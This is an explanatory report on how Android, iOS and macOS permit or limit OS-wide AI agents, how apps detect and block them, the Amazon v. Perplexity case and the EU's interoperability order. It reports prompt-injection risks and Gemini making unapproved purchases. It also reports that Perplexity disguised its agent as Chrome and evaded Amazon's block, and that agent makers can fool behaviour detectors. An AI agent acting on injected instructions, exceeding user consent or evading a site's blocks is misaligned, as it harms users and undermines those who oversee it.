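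The Full Disk Access dialogs rely on effort to deter users, while Private Folders relies on information. Effort mostly deters people who were already unsure, and Viticci expects experienced users to "happily click through" the warnings to give Codex or Claude full access. A count of 48,000 emails going back to 2009 might work better because it differs for each user and is hard to mistake for a standard warning. But the count doesn't show what the agent will do with the emails, which is what the user most needs to know.

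Apple's new warnings also don't reach the people whose choices prompted them, because permissions granted before macOS 27.3 stay in force. Someone who clicked "OK" for an agent in September will see the app's name in the menu bar but no count of exposed messages.

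## How Android and iOS limit phone agents

An ordinary phone app cannot see or operate another app, so a phone agent can work across apps only if the operating system makes an exception for it. Google's Computer Control framework makes one in Android for assistants that come with the phone. Apple has made no such exception on the iPhone, where even Siri can act in other companies' apps only through actions their developers have declared.

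### A Computer Control session

Suppose a user asks Gemini to book a ride to 14 Mill Street in Uber. Google's developer guide outlines the main stages of handling this request, and utzcoz, who read Android's source code in March 2026, describes the checks between them.

1. Gemini requests a session and names the apps it wants to operate, in this case only Uber. It could name up to six and use them one after another. Android accepts the request only from an app that holds the privileged ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission, which it reserves for software signed with keys it recognises.
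2. Android shows the user a system dialog with three answers: allow, always allow or don't allow. It filters touches on this dialog, so a malicious app can't lay a fake button over it and trick the user into agreeing.
3. If the phone is unlocked and no other session is running, Android creates a virtual display with its own touchscreen and keyboard, and Gemini opens Uber there. Uber runs with its existing data, so the user is already logged in.
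4. Gemini takes screenshots and requests taps, swipes and text, which Android delivers to Uber.
5. Gemini hands control to the user to confirm the ride. The user can also take over at any earlier point.
6. The session ends when Gemini closes it. Android also closes it if Gemini's own process stops.

The limit of one session comes from Google's guide. The March code allowed five at once, so Google has probably changed its mind.

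According to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, Gemini cannot access the rest of the device from this virtual window. How strictly Android enforces that depends on a setting in the code. In strict mode, a session can open only the apps that Gemini named at the start. In the older mode, it can open any app except the permission manager, which strict mode also blocks. A hostile message that took over Gemini therefore couldn't make it approve another app's request for the microphone.

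If the user opens Uber while Gemini is working in it, Android warns them and offers to wait or stop the task. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports draft wording for this warning from a test version, which includes a note that stopping may lose the progress so far.

### Limits that depend on Gemini

As on the Mac, the operating system can confine an agent to an app but can't evaluate each tap within it, so Gemini has to apply any finer limits. According to Google's help page, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a purchase. It also "aims to" ask before it messages the driver or changes a delivery address.

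These protections are weaker than the limit on apps, because a planted instruction that misleads the model may also keep it from pausing. Google warns that Gemini may mistakenly make a purchase without the user's permission, and tells users they are responsible for what it does, including unexpected purchases.

The help page also calls watching the task the most important protection, but the feature's main attraction is that nobody has to watch. In its July announcement for Samsung's new phones, Google (2026) told users they could work in other apps or close the phone while Gemini continued, and that Gemini would notify them when the task was ready for review. Users who do this will see the finished order, but probably not a mistake Gemini made along the way. For example, if the order looks right, they may never learn that Gemini also changed their saved address.

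### The user's three settings

Android has a "Screen automation" page in its settings, under special app access. When 9to5Google first found it, the Google app, which runs Gemini, was the only app listed. The user can choose:

- *Always allow*: Gemini can start sessions without the dialog.
- *Ask every time*: the dialog appears for each session. This was the default.
- *Don't allow*: Gemini can't operate other apps' screens, though it can still use connected apps through their declared functions.

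The setting applies to the assistant, with no separate switch for each app. In the March code, a user who tapped "Always allow" while booking a ride would also have approved a later session in a grocery app, and so would rely on Gemini to pick the right apps. Google's guide describes a dialog that appears the first time the framework interacts with a target app, so newer versions may ask about each app once.

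On Android, "Ask every time" produces fewer questions than the equivalent option on a Mac, because one dialog covers the whole session. Ten errands that each involve two apps would mean ten dialogs on Android and 20 on a Mac that asks about each app. The Android user learns less from each dialog, since the answer covers everything Gemini will do in both apps.

Employers have less control than users. Android lets a company restrict AppFunctions on the phones it manages, but utzcoz found no equivalent policy for Computer Control. Google partly makes up for this by barring work, school and supervised accounts from Gemini's screen automation. The lack of a policy still matters to companies whose staff keep work apps on a phone with a personal account, because Google's list of supported apps includes Slack and Microsoft Teams.

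### Which phones and apps have it

In principle, any manufacturer could preinstall an assistant that uses Computer Control, but on the phones sold with the feature, that assistant is Gemini. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced the feature in February for the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Galaxy S26 series, at first in the United States and Korea.

Task automation has spread since the middle of the year. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, reports that Gemini Intelligence, the package of Android features that includes it, reached the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold8 and Z Flip8 over the summer. On 10 November Thirumalai (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence*, announced that the package was coming to the Pixel 10 line and to Motorola's signature 27, which went on pre-order in the United States nine days later. Google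 extended task automation to the United Kingdom, India and Japan on the same day. The feature is still in beta and limited to adults.

The apps Gemini can control on each phone depend on a list that Google sends from its servers. Each entry pairs an app's name with its developer's certificate, so a counterfeit Uber app doesn't qualify. This is an advantage over Doubao, which opened fake copies of WeChat and Gmail in Zou and colleagues' tests.

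The list had 106 apps on 10 November and 114 two days later, on a newer release of Android 17. Siddiqui notes that most of the additions were Australian and Canadian, such as Best Buy Canada and KFC in Australia, although Google hadn't launched the feature in either country. Being listed also doesn't guarantee that Gemini can use an app. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the list, but Gemini couldn't yet work in them directly. The same list appeared on Siddiqui's Pixel 7a and Pixel 9 Pro XL, which don't have task automation, so Google must restrict the feature by phone model as well.

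Because the apps need no changes, Computer Control can operate ones whose developers did nothing to allow it, but only if Google has chosen them. (Whether a developer can get an app taken off the list, or block the agent in some other way, is a separate question.)

### Changes that Google is still testing

In August, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version of Android, for agents that can read information or take actions in apps. The page was still empty, but its wording suggested that it would cover other companies' agents as well as Google's. Google has also promised Android Halo, an indicator similar to those for the camera and microphone, which lights up while an agent works in the background.

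The March code refuses to start a session on a locked phone, but in July Vargas (2026) reported in *Android’s most powerful app permission* that Android 17 might let trusted apps control screen contents while the phone is locked, with a clearer warning to the user. This would help someone who asks for a taxi with wet hands. It would also weaken one of the few protections that don't depend on the user's attention, because a lock screen stops whoever picks up the phone from starting a task in the owner's accounts. The feature was unfinished, and Google may not release it in this form.

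### Other companies' agents on Android

ChatGPT, Claude and Muse can't get the Android permissions ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL or INJECT_EVENTS when a user downloads them from the app store. The remaining way to tap in other apps from the phone itself is through an accessibility service, and Google Play's rules now bar AI agents from using one.

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute" actions or decisions, but allows automation that follows fixed rules written by a person. An app may therefore use it to open the map whenever the phone connects to the car, but an agent may not use it to book a ride by working out the steps itself, even if the user asked for the ride and agreed to the access.

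Tools for disabled people are exempt if that is their main purpose. A company could publish an agent that books rides for blind users by operating Uber's screen, as long as Google verified it as an accessibility tool. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even though it would help some people who can't use their hands. Google groups assistants with antivirus software and password managers, which can use the interface for narrower purposes if they explain the use in a separate notice, get the user's agreement, and send Google a declaration with a video.

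The wording took effect on 28 January 2026, less than a month before Google announced Gemini's screen automation. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) presents it as a clarification of existing rules. The reasons it gives are that autonomous use can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. These are good reasons, given how often malware has abused accessibility services. An accessibility service also lacks most of Computer Control's safeguards, such as the separate display and the list of named apps. But Google could have offered Computer Control to other companies' assistants instead of keeping it for preinstalled ones. European rules on equal access are relevant to this choice.

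Google Play's rules cover only apps in Google's store. A user can install an agent from a downloaded file and turn on its accessibility service by hand. Since Android 13, the user has had to unlock that option in the settings first. Test versions of Android 17 added a restriction to Advanced Protection, an optional set of strict security settings. When it is on, only declared accessibility tools can use the accessibility interface, wherever the user got the app.

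An outside assistant can still do a few things without tapping the screen. Google Play lets an app request access to text messages and call logs if it is the phone's default app for texts, calls or assistance, according to Google's policy summary. Such routes are narrow. In unreleased Android code for ChatGPT, Mehta and AssembleDebug found that the assistant would use its access to notifications to pause, resume or skip a track, but couldn't open a music app or choose a new song. In the restaurant errand, such an assistant could perhaps text the friend an arrival time, but it would need a connector to the ride company to book the car.

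### Why an iPhone app can't operate another app

On the iPhone, the operating system sends each touch to the app on the screen, and Apple offers developers no function for creating a touch in someone else's app. iOS also has no counterpart to Android's accessibility services. Apple's own accessibility features, such as the VoiceOver screen reader, can read and press other apps' buttons, but other companies can't offer replacements for them. iOS has no permission that lets a phone app read other apps' notifications, the access at issue when Meta's employees discussed Muse.

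On iOS, an outside app can view the screen only through a screen broadcast, which the user starts and can stop. Cobrowse, which makes customer support software, lets a support worker take full control of a customer's Android phone after the customer turns on an accessibility service. On the iPhone, according to Cobrowse's *Full device remote control*, Apple's restrictions let the worker view the whole device but not control it. Cobrowse would have a strong commercial reason to offer control if it were possible.

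Like the support worker, an AI agent on the iPhone could watch a broadcast of the ride app and tell the user to tap the box marked "Where to?", but the user would have to tap it.

Agents do have ways around this, none of them as convenient as an assistant on the phone:

- An agent can operate web pages inside its own app, because those pages run in its own sandbox. The user has to log in there, since the app can't use Safari's cookies.
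- Apple's testing tools let a developer's Mac tap through apps on a connected iPhone. Like ADB, this suits researchers better than ordinary users.
- Apple's iPhone Mirroring shows the phone in a window on a Mac. An agent that controls the Mac's windows may be able to click in that one too, in which case the Mac's permissions decide what it can do on the phone.

### What Siri can see and do

Siri isn't an ordinary app, so the sandbox doesn't explain its limits. In iOS 27, it can read the screen to answer questions about it, and search messages, email and content other apps have connected to Apple's search index. It acts through App Intents.

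Apple could let Siri's model choose which buttons to press in apps, since iOS already has a way to press them. Voice Control, an accessibility feature, lets a person say "tap Book" and have iOS press the button, even in apps whose developers didn't plan for it. Whether Apple gives Siri this ability depends on policy and reliability.

In the restaurant errand, Siri can therefore find the address in the friend's message but may be unable to book the car, while Gemini can work through Uber's screens but can't look up an old WhatsApp message.

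### Tapping on Android, declared actions on iOS

| | Android with Gemini | iOS 27 with Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing other apps | Screenshots of up to six named apps per session | The current screen, plus content that apps have shared with the system |
| Acting in other apps | Declared functions, or taps and typing in apps on Google's list | Declared actions only |
| What a developer has to do | Nothing | Declare the action |
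| The user's main control | Always allow, ask every time or don't allow, plus a live view | Confirmation for actions that require it |
| Agents from the app store | No autonomous use of accessibility services | No access to other apps' controls |

If a developer does nothing to support phone agents, Siri can't press anything in their iPhone app, though it may read what the app displays when the user asks about the screen. On Android, an agent's ability to operate the app depends on whether Google has put it on its list, and the developer may find out only when customers mention it.

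A hostile message that tricks Siri can trigger only the actions that developers have published, with whatever confirmation those actions require. One that tricks Gemini can make it press any button in the apps named for the session, including buttons that a developer would never have offered to an assistant, such as the one that deletes the account. On either system, a developer can ask for the password again before such an action.

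Apple's approach leaves more tasks undone than Google's. Google could put 114 apps on Gemini's list without any work by their developers, so a food delivery company doesn't have to publish a function for ordering pizza. Google's approach already works for people in the supported countries who mainly want a ride or a meal.

Android and iOS impose similar limits on other AI companies. Neither lets an ordinary assistant from its app store tap through Uber for the user. A determined Android user can install an agent from outside Google Play or control the phone from a computer through ADB. On an iPhone, the only option is to control it from a computer.

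## Apps that detect and block agents

Google chooses which Android apps Gemini may operate, and the apps' developers have no formal say. Developers who object can still try to detect and block the agent. Several of China's largest apps did this in December 2025, within days of the launch of a phone with a built-in OS-wide agent.

### The Doubao phone

The phone maker ZTE and TikTok's owner ByteDance launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant preinstalled. The limited run, priced at 3,499 yuan (about $495), sold out. A demonstration video showed Doubao comparing prices across shopping apps and booking a restaurant. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists Taobao, JD.com and Trip.com among the apps Doubao could operate. It didn't need those companies' cooperation because ZTE had granted it INJECT_EVENTS, the permission to send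 simulated touches to any window.

Problems began on 3 December. According to Lv, Li and Zheng, in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it, with a message mentioning an "abnormality in the login environment". The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed warnings asking customers to disable the assistant before continuing.

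Tencent said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security checks. That explanation is plausible, since software that looks for malware should detect a program that reads the screen and simulates taps. But Tencent has objected to other companies' assistants before. According to Caixin, Tencent reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that suggested restaurants based on the user's WeChat conversations.

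ByteDance replied that Doubao operates the phone only after the user authorises it, and leaves payments and identity checks to the user. It then switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, Taobao and Alipay, also restricted the phone, as did Tencent's game *Honor of Kings*. ByteDance later limited Doubao in financial and gaming apps, citing security and fairness. Fairness matters most in games, where an agent that plays for its owner spoils the match for the other players.

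By 19 December, Doubao could no longer use WeChat, China's main messaging app, although it still had the same system permission as on launch day. The apps probably won because Tencent could easily do without the few people who owned an M153, while those people could hardly live in China without WeChat. ByteDance also had few other phones to turn to, as most manufacturers had declined to give Doubao such deep access.

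The banks couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's, according to Sacks (2026) in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*. Sacks also describes a viral video in which a user found that their bank balance, displayed on the Doubao phone, was visible on other devices logged in to the same assistant. The video shows that information could travel from a phone the bank had checked to devices the bank knew nothing about, but it doesn't show that ByteDance stored the balance.

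On the day of the launch, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, a Chinese standards body, published guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. Under the guidelines, an agent must not get past another app's verification by simulating the user's behaviour. Lv and colleagues add that a "dual authorization mechanism" would take time to set up. If this mechanism requires both the user and the app to agree, it resembles Android's multi-party consent rule.

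China had not settled on binding rules by March 2026. Sacks's industry contacts in Beijing said regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed standards under which an agent would detect a risky action, such as a transfer, and hand control back to the user. Other proposals would keep chat and photo processing on the phone, or apply competition law so that Doubao couldn't steer shoppers to ByteDance's own shop. ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and other manufacturers.

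Sacks reports that Alipay has a service called Zhixiabao, through which agents can use functions such as food delivery inside the app. Alibaba could therefore allow agents to use functions it had chosen while blocking agents that operated its screens.

### Screens that cannot be captured

Android developers can mark a window as secure with a setting called FLAG_SECURE, which keeps the window out of screenshots and screen recordings. If a bank marks its balance page this way, an agent that works from screenshots receives a black rectangle.

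The setting also blacks out the customer's own screenshots, such as one taken to save proof of a payment or to show a relative which button doesn't work. It doesn't stop taps or remove the page's text from the interface tree, so an accessibility service can still read the balance. It is also weaker against an assistant that the manufacturer has built into the phone, because Android has a system-level permission for software that captures secure windows, and the manufacturer controls who gets it.

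In May 2025 Signal added a similar setting, "Screen security", to its Windows app to keep out Microsoft's Recall, whose saved screenshots preserved messages meant to disappear. Signal turned the setting on by default on Windows 11. It relies on the kind of protection that stops people from taking screenshots of films, so a screenshot of the computer shows no Signal chats.

Signal said that Microsoft had left it no better choice. Recall skips private windows in the main browsers, but Microsoft had not given other apps a way to exclude themselves from Recall alone, so Signal had to block every kind of screen capture. To take a screenshot of a chat, a user has to find the option, turn it off and dismiss a warning. Signal also cautioned that the option could interfere with some screen readers and with magnifiers for people with poor sight.

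Signal's screenshot block is easier to judge than the Doubao case because Signal is a non-profit that sells no advertising, so it had no income to protect. Users can also turn the block off. But it can't distinguish a program the user distrusts from one the user has asked for help. If the friend in the restaurant errand sends the address through Signal, a desktop agent that relies on screenshots won't see it. The block also protects the conversation only on the user's own device, and the friend may have turned it off on theirs.

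### Hiding controls from accessibility services

Developers can also remove elements from the interface tree. Android's older setting for this hides an element from every accessibility service. If a bank uses it to hide its "Pay" button from malware, the button also disappears for TalkBack, Android's screen reader, so a blind customer can't pay.

Android 14 introduced a narrower setting that limits access to an element to services that declare themselves accessibility tools. TalkBack can still read the "Pay" button, but an automation app's accessibility service can't unless it makes the same declaration. Google Play checks these declarations, but an app installed from a downloaded file can declare whatever its developer likes. The button also still appears in ordinary screenshots, so a developer who wants to hide it there too must also use FLAG_SECURE.

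Some apps go further and refuse to run while an unfamiliar accessibility service is on. This stops many malicious apps, but it can also shut out people who control their phones by switch or voice with a tool the app's developer doesn't recognize. They may have to choose between using that tool and using their banking app.

AI assistants can make this worse for people who don't think they are using an agent at the time. Sacks describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six Chinese phones with AI assistants. Some of the assistants turned on accessibility access to hail a ride in the Didi app and left it on afterwards. A bank that checks for such access could refuse the customer hours after the ride. The same check would have missed an agent that used INJECT_EVENTS on the Doubao phone.

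### Checking the device and the user's behaviour

An app can check whether someone has tampered with the phone. On Android, Google's Play Integrity service returns a signed verdict on whether the app is genuine and the phone runs a certified version of Android. The app's developer can also request a warning when other running apps may be able to capture the screen or control the phone. Google excludes verified accessibility services from this warning, so most blind users don't trigger it.

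These checks cause problems for people who have installed a different version of Android, sometimes to protect their privacy, and for people whose phones lack Google's services, as phones sold in China generally do. They are also a poor way to detect a built-in agent, because an integrity check looks for software that the manufacturer didn't approve, and ZTE approved Doubao. One technician told Lv and colleagues that the assistant was in effect part of the operating system.

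The remaining approach is to look for behaviour that seems unlike a person's. An agent may tap the exact centre of every button, pause for several seconds while the model works, and type an address without a single correction, while the phone's motion sensors register no movement. Companies keep secret which signals they check so that fraudsters can't avoid them, but an agent's maker can still avoid some, for example by varying the position and pressure of each tap.

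Disabled people also produce unusual input. A screen reader can press a button without a touch, just as an agent with an accessibility service can. And when few users have agents, even an accurate detector mostly bothers the wrong people. Suppose an app has 10 million users, of whom 1% use an agent, and its detector flags 95% of the agent users and 1% of everyone else:

- Agent users flagged: 100,000 × 0.95 = 95,000
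- Other people flagged: 9,900,000 × 0.01 = 99,000

More than half of the people flagged would be flagged only for moving or typing in an unusual way. The detector would often flag the same people repeatedly, because someone with a tremor has it every day.

A milder response is to ask for a fingerprint before a payment. An OS-wide agent can read a one-time code in the messages app, but it can't provide a fingerprint. The check takes a second or two and applies to every customer, though the agent can still do every step before the payment.

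| Means | What can get past it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a window as not capturable | Software that reads the interface tree; system software with a special permission | Anyone who wants a screenshot; some users of magnifiers and screen readers |
| Hiding elements from accessibility services | Agents that work from screenshots; services that falsely declare themselves accessibility tools | Blind users, if the developer picks the broader setting |
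| Refusing to run while an accessibility service is on | Agents with system-level access | Users of less common assistive tools |
| Checking the device's integrity | Agents that the manufacturer preinstalled | Owners of phones with other versions of Android |
| Looking for unusual behaviour | Agents that imitate people well | People whose disability changes how they tap and type |

### Whether an Android app can refuse Gemini

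An official way for apps to refuse automation would be a simpler solution. As of May 2026, Google's guide to Computer Control did not describe one. The only limits it mentioned on which apps an assistant automates were the user's permission and the assistant maker's choice.

A developer who wants to keep Gemini out has to rely on indirect means. Google keeps the list of eligible apps, so the developer can ask for removal, though the guide contains no procedure for this. Connecting the app to Gemini through declared functions seems to have kept screen automation out of WhatsApp. The developer could also use FLAG_SECURE, but the guide doesn't cover whether the agent's virtual display respects it. An app might be able to detect that it is running on a virtual display, but this check could also catch people casting the app to a television or monitor.

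Most companies on Google's list sell meals, rides or groceries and may welcome the orders. The lack of a way to refuse agents matters more to a company that earns money while customers browse, and to a bank that has to handle disputed transfers.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have considered a similar refusal on the web. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop in the user's Amazon account. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had identified Comet's agent in its store in August 2025, and that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to operate openly. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

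A browser normally sends each website a short text, the user-agent string, that gives its name and version. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The case then moved quickly:

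- On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred the Assistant from Amazon's store until the court decided the case.
- The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.
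- On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges vacated (cancelled) the injunction.
- Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

The district court had reasoned that Amazon's refusal made the Assistant's access unauthorised, even though users had let it into their own accounts. The appeals court decided the case on the earlier question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person, and concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool.

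That left either the user or Perplexity as the one accessing Amazon, and the judges looked at how the data moves. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. So it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

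Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures, a social media aggregator, liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges said that case was different because Power Ventures' own systems had sent messages on Facebook without going through a user's computer. They also worried that under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary people could face criminal charges for using an AI browser.

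Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. For example, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find a shopper the best price, but they considered this harm abstract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

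### What the decision leaves open

The decision concerned a temporary order, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They also limited the decision to the two hacking laws and to Comet's design. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

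The reasoning probably extends to an agent such as Claude on a laptop or Gemini on a phone, because the user's own device contacts the ride company and the AI company's servers receive only screenshots. It extends less easily to an agent whose browser runs in the AI company's data centre, because the company's computers then contact the website. Cooley warns developers that such designs carry more legal risk. Two agents could therefore be treated differently for making the same clicks in the same account.

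The decision also leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its users. In an earlier dispute, LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from copying public profiles, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon may have a harder time than LinkedIn, because it would have to show that Perplexity is bound by terms that the shopper accepted.

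*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That statement could matter a great deal if it concerns how Perplexity's servers communicate, because the August decision depended on that point.

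Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta had declined. According to a headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. The appeals court's decision doesn't prevent this, because it dealt with whether Amazon could use hacking law against Perplexity and didn't require Amazon to admit any agent.

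### Who should decide

Companies have good reasons to want a say in whether agents use their apps. A bank that can't tell an agent from its customer has more trouble spotting a thief, and a shop has to handle the complaint when an agent orders the wrong pushchair. Prompt injection makes this worse, because an agent may place an order based on instructions a stranger wrote on a web page. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps the details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

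Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a delivery company runs its own storefront and deals with the restaurant as a business, while the Assistant uses the customer's own account, as a relative might if asked to help. EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, argues that the user operates the tool and that large companies too often use the CFAA to intimidate developers of useful tools.

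Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the judges didn't settle which comparison was better. Amazon has the stronger argument for security purposes, because autofill doesn't choose products or read strangers' reviews.

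App companies also have money at stake. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if agents shop without anyone looking at its pages. Amazon's own shopping assistant keeps customers on its site. In China, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". A company can have both financial and security motives, so profiting from a block doesn't prove that its security concerns are false.

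A company that blocks agents mainly because it is worried about fraud should be willing to let in one that identifies itself, keeps within agreed limits and asks the customer before paying. Seeing how a company treats such an agent is therefore one way to test its motives. Amazon says it wants agents to be open about what they are, but also that they must respect a business's decision not to take part. An agent that identifies itself is easy for Amazon to block, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to identify its own.

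Customers can lose out whichever company wins. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks where the decision leaves users if Perplexity isn't responsible for the access. Amazon could try to sue them for breaking its terms, though suing its own customers would be bad for business. It could more easily suspend their accounts. WeChat did something similar when it logged out owners of the Doubao phone, who had only used a feature that came with the phone.

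## Who may build an OS-wide assistant

An agent needs the operating system's permission to work across apps, and the companies that control that permission have their own assistants. Google reserves Computer Control for preinstalled software, which so far means Gemini. On the iPhone, Siri can carry out actions in other companies' apps, but ChatGPT can't. These limits help stop a malicious download from taking over a phone. They also prevent a company with a better model than Google's from offering Android users an agent that books a car by operating the Uber app.

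In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to give competitors' assistants access to its operating system. Apple has a similar dispute with the Commission over Siri.

### What Google has to open

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how this applies to AI assistants on Android. The next day, Google Play's ban on autonomous agents using accessibility services took effect.

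The European Commission adopted its decision on 16 July. According to the Commission's Q&A page, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require a rival to be certified.

| Purpose | Feature | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button | No |
| | Wake word, such as "Hey Google" | No |
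| Knowing the context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Acting | Functions that apps declare, through AppFunctions | Yes |
| | Screen automation, through Computer Control | Yes |
| | System settings and media playback | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models | No |
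| | Running the rival's own on-device models | No |
| | Working in the background | No |

An assistant needs something from each group to handle the restaurant errand. It has to hear the request, find the friend's address, operate the ride app and keep running while the user does something else. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from a Brussels think tank, called the Commission's April draft "well-targeted" because the draft identified the access points an assistant needs to work properly on Android.

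Google has to provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and it must be as effective as what Gemini uses. Google can't limit access to the phone's default assistant, and when it gives Gemini a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. Google must also open eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Maps and Messages, to rival assistants through declared functions.

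Manufacturers can still preinstall an assistant and set it as the default, so Gemini will probably keep an advantage among people who never change their settings. A rival can use an app's declared functions only if both the developer and the user have chosen to share them. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, so a bank that dislikes Gemini tapping through its app may have to deal with several such agents. But the decision binds only Google, so an app can still try to block a certified assistant, as Amazon did with Perplexity's.

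### When the changes take effect

News reports often give July 2027, which comes from the press release, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It says users will start to benefit "as of July 2027". The Commission's question-and-answer page gives the actual deadline: Google must include the changes in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The full timetable is:

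- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft terms for the certification programme, for comment by other companies and the Commission.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications.
- 1 August 2027: the features must be available.
- 1 August 2028: the phone must be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

Each application must receive an answer within four weeks. A company that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before the August deadline.

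### Google as the certifier

Google will write the certification rules for its competitors. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and independent organisations will issue certificates alongside Google. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, points out that Google approves those organisations, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant could cause serious and immediate harm to users. The measures don't define how strong that evidence must be.

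Some of the conditions are hard to measure. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but no current agent resists every attack, so Google must decide how much resistance is adequate.

Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction with the Commission's earlier decision on how the iPhone must work with other companies' devices. In that decision, the Commission said a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7) or exclude other companies merely because it didn't trust them. According to the analysis, the Commission most likely considers AI agents riskier than headphones or watches. That distinction seems reasonable, since an AI agent could empty a user's bank account. But it gives Google partial control over competitors' access to the most valuable features.

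Outsiders will also see less of how Google complies. The April draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of its regular progress reports. Now Google must automatically supply a public version only of the final report on each feature, and the Commission has to request one for the others. Rivals will find it harder to spot delays before the deadline.

### Google's objections and its court case

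Google says in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that AI assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, "with phone makers playing a key role in vetting them". It argues that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that safeguard.

The Commission replies that users will decide which features each assistant can access, that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and that Google can require certification for the most sensitive features. It also says Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect Android's integrity.

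Certification addresses much of Google's complaint, because an independent check can replace the manufacturer's. The independent check may be stricter, since ZTE approved Doubao, which opened counterfeit apps in Zou and colleagues' tests. A manufacturer's approval is also a business deal, so an assistant that meets every security standard can still be refused.

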